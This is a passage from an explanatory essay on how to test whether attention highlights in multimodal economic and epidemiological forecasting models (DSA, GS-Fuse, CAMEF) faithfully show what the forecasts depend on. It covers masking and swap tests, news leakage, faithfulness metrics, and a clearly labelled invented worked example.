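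These conditions fit both audits. Weather forecasts add information that past solar output doesn't contain, and Xu and colleagues had a lot of data. Time-MMD has short series and texts whose vectors hardly change. But the agreement is not fully independent, because eight of the 14 datasets come from Time-MMD. The comparisons also test only whether adding text improves accuracy. Where a fused model did better, Zhang, Han and colleagues would still have needed to swap the text to show that its content caused the improvement.

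### Masking the most attended weeks

Swapping the text can show that its content matters, but not whether attention weights identify the parts that matter most. In *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other*, Hashemi, Hooshmand and Razzaghi (2026) tested the weights in Dual-Stream Attention (DSA), a model that predicts 12 weeks of influenza-like illness in the United States from 36 weeks of surveillance figures and accompanying text.

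DSA has two cross-attention modules. One uses each week's numbers to query the weekly texts, and the other uses each week's text to query the weekly numbers. For each module, Hashemi and colleagues masked the three weeks with the highest attention weights, three random weeks or the three weeks with the lowest weights. The table gives the resulting increase in MSE. Without masking, the MSE averaged 1.12 across ten seeds.

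| Direction, as the paper labels it | Highest three weeks | Random three weeks | Lowest three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text → Numerical | 1.444 | 0.167 | 0.003 |
| Numerical → Text | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

In both directions, the most attended weeks mattered most. The effect of 1.44 more than doubled the error, and a reader could easily take it as proof that attention had found the important text. The paper's equations suggest otherwise:

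$$A_{n \to t} = \text{MHA}(Q = Z_{\text{num}},\; K = V = Z_{\text{text}})$$

$$A_{t \to n} = \text{MHA}(Q = Z_{\text{text}},\; K = V = Z_{\text{num}})$$

MHA stands for multi-head attention, and $Z_{\text{num}}$ and $Z_{\text{text}}$ are the weekly vectors for the numbers and the text. Attention weights apply to the keys and values, which are the numbers in the text-to-numerical direction, so the most attended weeks in that direction are weeks of numeric data. The description of the masking test refers back to these equations. If the test follows them, masking three weeks of numbers raised the MSE by 1.44, while masking three weeks of text raised it by only 0.035.

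The paper is inconsistent on this point. Its section on removing parts of the model uses the label "Text to Numerical" for numbers that query text, and an appendix attributes the large effect to the loss of text. This usage would reverse the interpretation.

The effect of removing all the text favours the equations. With one seed, a version of DSA without text had an MSE of 1.085, compared with 1.032 for the full model. The difference of about 0.05 is smaller than the usual variation between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.096). It would be surprising if removing three weeks of text changed the MSE by 1.44 when removing all 36 weeks changed it so little. This comparison is not decisive, because Hashemi and colleagues trained the version without text separately, and it could have learned to compensate for the missing text.

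If the equations are right, masking the most attended text increased the error by about 3 percent, compared with 2 percent for masking random text. This weakly supports text highlights in DSA. The result for highlights on the numeric history is much stronger.

Hashemi and colleagues point out a simpler explanation even for the numeric result. In the text-to-numerical direction, the most attended weeks were overwhelmingly the most recent. Recent data matter in most forecasting models, so a rule that always marked the last three weeks might do as well as the attention weights. Comparing highly attended weeks with less attended weeks of about the same age would separate the two explanations. As with other deletion tests, the unfamiliar input may also add to the error.

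The unit of text tested also matters. DSA averages the token vectors for each week before cross-attention, so its attention weights can rank weeks but not words. A successful masking test would support a display that marked the report from the second week of January, but not the word "fever" within it.

### Confidence intervals and easy comparisons

Hashemi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the increases in error. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, report them for a similar test on a model that has no text input and predicts hospital patients' next measurements from earlier ones. They used Serrano and Smith's method to remove the three most attended variables and measured the change in error on the same predictions. MSE rose by 0.0417 (95 percent confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420) from about 0.002. Removing the three least attended variables had almost no effect.

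The narrow interval shows that the average effect would change little with a different sample of predictions. But the interval applies to only one trained model, so it doesn't cover variation between seeds.

Comparing the most and least attended inputs is also an easy test to pass. The deletion formula for a single attention head multiplies an input's value effect by $a_j/(1-a_j)$, so when Joshi and Hauskrecht's method removes an input with a weight of 0.001, the output will barely change unless that value effect is very large. Random inputs, which Hashemi and colleagues included, are a more demanding comparison. A ranking by attention times gradient would be more demanding still, because it would show whether the weights rank inputs as well as a method that includes value effects.

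Masking can't show that the words affect the forecast. DSA adds a learned vector for each week's position to the text before cross-attention. Masking a week of text may remove this vector along with the words, so the forecast could change even if the model ignored the text's content. Replacing the text for the three most attended weeks with text from another season, while keeping the position vectors unchanged, would test the effect of the content directly.

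## How to test and read a highlighted announcement

Most readers of a highlighted announcement see the marked words beside a forecast and decide how far to trust the forecast without masking or replacing any of the text. Two user studies, one with photographs and one with medical abstracts, have measured whether similar displays help people.

### What readers gain from highlights

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) randomly assigned 180 people to nine groups. Everyone saw bird photographs and the species an image classifier had predicted. One group got no explanation, five saw heat maps of the important regions, and three saw other kinds of explanation, such as how a photograph would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. Participants then judged which images the classifier would get right.

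The heat maps did not significantly improve these judgements, but explanations based on hypothetical changes and explanations based on concepts such as stripes each did. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps at 1.5 to 2.1 and that of the other explanations at 6.1 to 7.4. Heat maps also didn't help people tell a more reliable network from a less reliable one.

Despite the paper's title, none of its heat maps shows a Transformer's attention weights over tokens. Akula and Zhu chose image classification because earlier studies had found that heat maps match feature importance there. Even a fairly faithful heat map may therefore do little to help people predict a model's mistakes, although groups of about 20 are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

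*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) studied highlights made from a language model's attention weights. Five medical experts each classified 200 abstracts by study design, with the model's predicted category and its probability on screen. They rated the probability above 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, but the highlighted words no higher than about 3.

The ratings also depended on how the highlights were displayed. For systematic reviews, coloured backgrounds averaged 2.58 and bars under the words averaged 1.75, although the weights came from the same model. The ratings therefore can't measure faithfulness. The experts rated how helpful they found the highlights, and these ratings don't measure whether the highlights improved their classifications.

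Economists often read highlights more confidently. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, write that attention displays let analysts see which words drive the classification of a central bank text. Their examples are a model that focuses on "transitory" or "watchful" in a Fed statement, and the Bundesbank's MILA system, which highlights the phrases behind a negative sentiment score. They give no test or source for either. They also describe a retail forecasting model whose attention moves to holidays when an economist would expect it to. They take this as validating the model's economic logic, but a highlight can look plausible to an economist without showing what the model relies on.

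*FedNLP*, an older system for Fed communications, shows the risk of judging a model by how expert its highlights look. Lee, Youn and colleagues (2021) trained several models to predict whether the Fed would lower, maintain or raise its interest rate, and used LIME to mark the most influential words. The marked words differed between models even when the predictions agreed. FinBERT, a language model for financial text, picked out more financial and economic jargon than any other model, yet in testing it detected no rate changes, only "maintain" decisions.

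### Why announcements are hard to test

Central banks reuse much of their wording from one meeting to the next. A phrase that appears in every statement can't by itself explain why a model's forecasts differ between meetings, and deleting it gives the model an unfamiliar kind of text.

Announcements also repeat facts, and news reports repeat them again, so deleting one mention may have little effect.

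Numbers are a further difficulty because their effect on markets depends on what investors expected. Zhang and colleagues open their paper on GS-Fuse with examples. The Fed raised rates by 0.25 percentage points on 16 March 2022, and the S&P 500 rose 2.24 percent. That August, a speech in which the Fed's chairman warned of "far greater pain" sent the major indexes down by more than 3 percent. The inflation release for January 2024 was "hotter than expected", and the S&P 500 fell 1.37 percent. An official release gives the inflation rate but not the rate investors expected. A highlight on the number could therefore be perfectly faithful and still not show how the number differed from expectations.

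Finally, there are few independent events. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, holds eight scheduled meetings a year, or 184 from 2002 to 2024. The last fifth of GS-Fuse's data on one-month Treasury yields, which its designers reserved for testing, would contain fewer than 20 of these meetings.

### News coverage in the GS-Fuse data

GS-Fuse's data table lists 1,482 "FOMC" event days for 2002–2024, about eight times the number of scheduled meetings. Even if the release of each meeting's minutes counted as a separate event, there would be only 368. The table also lists 2,874 event days for gross domestic product, about one calendar day in three, although the official releases are monthly. Speeches and unscheduled meetings may account for some of the FOMC days, but much of the text must be news coverage.

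Zhang and colleagues found this coverage by searching FNSPID, a collection of financial news, and keeping articles whose text vectors were similar enough to the average for that type of announcement. They checked borderline cases by hand.

This method selects articles by topic, whether they appeared before or after the market reacted. The paper describes no check for articles that report the reaction. If the model receives a story that begins "Stocks rallied after the Fed's decision" as if it were published with the announcement, its input already contains part of the outcome it is meant to predict. A highlight on "rallied" could pass every test of faithfulness even though the model would be useless for real forecasting.

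An auditor would need to compare each article's publication time with the start of the forecast period and exclude articles that have a date but no time. Running the tests on official texts alone would be a useful second check.

There may also be less independent evidence than the number of articles suggests. The table lists 16,302 FOMC articles, exactly 11 for each event day. The GS-Fuse paper doesn't explain this number, but it would fit one original plus the ten rewritten versions of each announcement generated for an earlier model, CAMEF.

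### The test sequence

The following order puts the tests that can rule out most first:

1. Find the score on the forecast path. Replace the scores behind the display with random numbers in the trained model. If the forecasts stay the same, as GS-Fuse's equations imply for its salience scores, the highlights can at best correlate with what the forecast depends on.
2. Swap the whole text. Use an announcement of the same type from another date and keep every numeric input fixed. Record how far each forecast moves as well as the change in average error, which hardly moved in the audit of TATS, MM-TSFLIB and AURORA. If the forecasts do not move, the remaining steps are unnecessary.
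3. Delete the highlighted passages, then delete random passages of the same length, and compare the effects.
4. Make realistic edits. For example, change a rate range from 0–0.25 percent to 0.25–0.50 percent wherever it appears, and change "keep" to "raise". Decide beforehand which way the forecast should move.
5. Repeat the tests on copies of the model trained with different seeds.
6. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling events, not individual texts.

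The third step requires a fair comparison. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same number of unique tokens for every explanation method it compares. Random passages should also come from positions similar to those of the marked passages, because *Explanation Bias is a Product* found that attribution methods favour certain words and positions even when the model can learn nothing from them in the training data. A stricter comparison would use unmarked passages with as many numbers and economic terms as the marked ones. If a fact appears twice, the tester should delete the two mentions both separately and together.

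The fourth step also needs a control, such as replacing a phrase with a close synonym or changing the weekday of the meeting. If these edits change the forecast as much as a new rate range does, the model is responding more to unfamiliar wording than to policy.

In the sixth step, the tester repeatedly draws whole events at random with replacement, keeping all the texts about each event together, and recalculates the average effect each time. García-García and colleagues recommend a related method, block bootstrapping, to put intervals around attribution scores. They also recommend flagging scores whose sign contradicts economic theory. Those flags are useful warnings about the model, but they don't show that the explanation is unfaithful, because a faithful explanation of a badly trained model should have the wrong sign.

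Resampling individual texts would make the results look too precise. If each event has $n$ texts and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent texts by a factor of

$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

With eight texts per event and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the variance is 4.5 times what a text-by-text calculation would give, so the margin of error is about 2.1 times as large. Events on neighbouring days also belong in the same group, because their two-day forecast periods overlap.

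### Choosing what to measure

The result of a deletion experiment can depend on how the tester scores it. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the tester removes the marked words, and sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when the tester keeps only those words. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

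Repetition in an announcement is enough to make comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank two highlights differently. Suppose a statement mentions high inflation twice, and this raises a yield forecast by 0.06 percentage points whether the model reads one mention or both. A sentence on asset sales adds 0.02, for a total of 0.08. If one highlight marks a single mention of inflation, removing that mention doesn't change the forecast, but keeping only that mention preserves 0.06 of the 0.08. If another highlight marks the asset-sales sentence, removing that sentence changes the forecast by 0.02, and keeping only that sentence preserves 0.02. The asset-sales highlight therefore does better on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency.

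Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criterion has to fit the claim made for the explanation and how people will use it. The ranking claim is that the forecast depends more on the marked words than on others. Comprehensiveness fits that claim better than sufficiency does, as long as the tester removes all mentions of a repeated fact together. Sufficiency would fit the claim that the marked words are enough to produce the forecast.

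In classification, a higher score means more support for the predicted class, and Shanklin and colleagues limit their analysis to outputs with this kind of direction. A higher yield forecast doesn't mean more support for anything, so the tester should use the absolute size of the change in the forecast to test the ranking claim and the sign of that change to test the direction claim.

### Measures that reward keeping more words

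Some measures rate an explanation higher just because it keeps more of the text. Zhao and Shan proposed "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in which each word's importance score sets the probability of keeping or removing it. In the sufficiency test, a method that gives every word a fairly high score keeps much of the text, so the model's output stays close to the original even if the scores are meaningless.

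Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this effect with a Llama model on film reviews. Random scores kept an average of 80 words and scored 0.132 on sufficiency (higher is better), while last-layer attention kept 17 words and scored 0.052. Random scores beat six of the seven real methods.

Their remedy is to compare all methods at the same expected share of retained words, $\pi$. They raise each of the $m$ scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text so that

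$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Two words with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have an average score of 0.60. Squaring the scores gives 0.81 and 0.09, which lowers the average to 0.45 without changing the words' ranking.

With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency of all methods for both language models in the study. Attention scored higher than random by 0.07 for one model and 0.10 for the other. But attention and random scores were still nearly equal on comprehensiveness, at 0.77 and 0.78 for one model and 0.51 and 0.50 for the other. So the correction removes an unfair penalty on attention, but it doesn't make attention a reliable guide to what the output depends on.

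The same problem can arise with ordinary deletion. GS-Fuse's highlights cover about 45 percent of the words in the printed producer-price passage. Removing that much text would probably change a forecast more than removing the 5 percent of words that another method ranks highest, even if the other method's ranking is better.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster predicts how many basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) the five-year Treasury yield will move in the day after a Fed decision. The test data cover 30 meetings, each with the official statement and five news reports, 180 texts in all. All the reports appeared before the forecast period began. The display marks the 12-word passage with the most cross-attention, which usually contains the target range for interest rates.

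Randomising the attention weights changes the forecasts, so the model uses those weights to compute its forecasts. The other results are averages over five copies of the model with different seeds.

| Test (invented data) | Average, basis points | 95% interval, resampling meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole text: size of change | 3.0 | 2.3 to 3.7 |
| Delete the marked passage: size of change | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
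| Delete a random 12-word passage: size of change | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Difference between the two deletions | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| State a rate range 0.25 points higher: signed change | +0.4 | −0.2 to +1.0 |

The results support the claim that the model uses the text, because swapping in a different text changes the forecast by an average of 3 basis points. They don't show that the text improves the forecasts. The mean squared error is 36.0 with the right texts and 36.4 with the wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

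The ranking claim also holds in a limited form. Deleting the marked passage has more than twice the effect of deleting a random one, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. The tester has not yet compared the marked passage with other passages that contain numbers and economic terms.

The results do not support the claim that a higher rate range raises the forecast. The average effect is slightly positive, but its interval includes zero, and the forecast rises in only three of the five copies. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 between texts on the same meeting, treating all 180 texts as independent would have given an interval of about 0.1 to 0.7, and the claim would have appeared to pass.

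These averages describe the display in general, so a report about a particular statement also needs results for that statement. Suppose the model forecasts a rise of 5.0 basis points from one statement, and 3.4 after the tester deletes the marked passage, which gives the rate range. That is a change of 1.6 points, and none of 99 random deletions changes the forecast by more than 1.3. This supports the ranking claim for that statement. It doesn't establish that the rate range pushed the forecast up, because a Fed decision without a rate range is an unnatural text, and the realistic edit showed no clear direction.

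Nothing in the example tests the market claim, because every result is a change in the model's forecast.

### Reliance by the model and cause in the market

A forecasting model can rely on words that had no effect on prices. It may have learned a coincidence from its training data, or been given a news report that describes the market's reaction. Prices can also move because of information the model never received, such as an answer at a press conference.

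The GS-Fuse paper contains both the stronger and the weaker reading. Its introduction says the alignment module can identify the parts of a text that "account for observed market reactions". In the closing discussion, Zhang and colleagues decline to make a full causal claim. They acknowledge that they assume announcements are outside shocks to the market, and that they don't model every other influence on prices or every change in market conditions.

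The same caution should apply to the highlights. Even if a revised GS-Fuse passed all six steps, the results would show only how the model responds to text. Evidence about the market would require a separate study of expectations and finely timed prices.

### Rewritten announcements in CAMEF

Zhang and colleagues already have material for realistic edits, because they used a language model to write ten counterfactual versions of each announcement for CAMEF. The language model summarised the announcement, rated how positive it was about the economy, and then changed the key figures and phrases to match a different rating. They instructed it to leave the format and neutral wording alone.

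CAMEF uses these versions for training, together with real announcements of other types from nearby dates. For a real announcement with vector $P$, a counterfactual with vector $P'$ and a vector $T$ for the prices before the release, the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; d(P,T) - d(P',T) + 1\bigr)$$

where $d$ is a distance. The loss falls to zero once the real text is closer to the prices than the counterfactual by a margin of at least 1.

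The loss in this training uses prices from before the announcement, as GS-Fuse's matching loss does, although the designers present the training as teaching the model how events cause market movements. Nobody knows what would have happened after a counterfactual announcement either. If the real texts keep their official wording, the model might reduce the loss by recognising which texts a language model wrote.

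This training may still improve forecasts. Without it, the average error across five series was 37 percent higher for one-day forecasts and 34 percent higher for two-day forecasts. But the benefit was uneven, and the two-day error on the S&P 500 was almost the same with and without it.

The counterfactuals would make a more informative test. A researcher could give the trained model all ten versions of an announcement with the same past prices and check whether the forecast changes steadily as the text becomes more positive. The model's training data included texts of this kind, so they are less unusual inputs than announcements with missing words. Because each version changes several facts at once, the test could support a claim about an announcement's general tone, but not about a particular phrase. Testing the effect of the rate range, for example, would require versions that differ only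 in that range.

### Forecasts from named features

Another approach is to convert the text into named features before forecasting. In *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals*, Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik (2026) did this with 927 articles about US and Canadian monetary policy. A language model labelled each article as favouring tighter policy, looser policy, neither or a mixture. Kodeih and colleagues used these labels and the publication times to build features such as the number of Fed articles in the past 24 hours.

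They removed the features one at a time, retrained the models each time, and measured the loss in R², the share of variation that the forecasts explain. They also calculated bootstrap intervals and corrected for the number of features tested. Removing a feature that records only whether policy news appeared in that hour caused the largest loss, 0.012 (95 percent interval 0.006 to 0.018). Recent Fed articles that took a position on policy contributed 0.005.

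This result makes the choice of replacement text in a swap test important. A model's forecast may depend mostly on whether an announcement has arrived and only a little on its content. Replacing the announcement with another of the same type isolates the effect of the content, whereas deleting it would mix the two effects.

Claims about named features are easier to check because a researcher can remove exactly the feature a report mentions. However, Kodeih and colleagues removed features in a fixed order, so the loss from removing each one depends on which were already gone. Removing the timing features as a group reduced R² by only 0.0005. No model beat the simple forecast that the exchange rate would stay the same, and at one hour the best model's error was about eight times that of the simple forecast.

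The models did better at predicting direction. At one hour, they were right 66.1 percent of the time, compared with 63.1 percent for always choosing the more common outcome. But weekend gaps in the data are filled with the last available price, and an unchanged price is scored as a fall, so some of the gain may come from recognising when the market was closed.

Named features show how the forecast depends on a label such as "tighter policy", but not which words led the language model to assign it. Kodeih and colleagues compared 100 labels with their own reading and found them generally consistent, which supports the labels' accuracy but doesn't explain why the model assigned them.

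### Wording for each level of evidence

Anyone who publishes a highlighted announcement should report how many events and seeds the tests covered, how large the effects were, and which tests nobody has run. The table gives wording that each kind of evidence could support if the result holds across events and seeds.

| Evidence | Justifiable wording |
|---|---|
| The display alone | "The alignment module gave these words its highest scores." |
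| Changing the scores changes the forecast | "The model used these scores to compute its forecast." |
| Swapping announcements changes the forecast | "The forecast depends on what the announcement says." |
| The right text gives a lower error on later events than other texts do | "The content of the announcements made the forecasts more accurate." |
| Deleting marked passages has more effect than deleting others of equal length | "The forecasts depended more on the marked passages than on other passages of the same length." |
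| Realistic edits move the forecast in a consistent direction | "The model forecast higher yields when the statement gave a higher rate range." |
| A separate study of expectations, short-term price changes and other news | "The unexpected part of the rate decision raised yields." |
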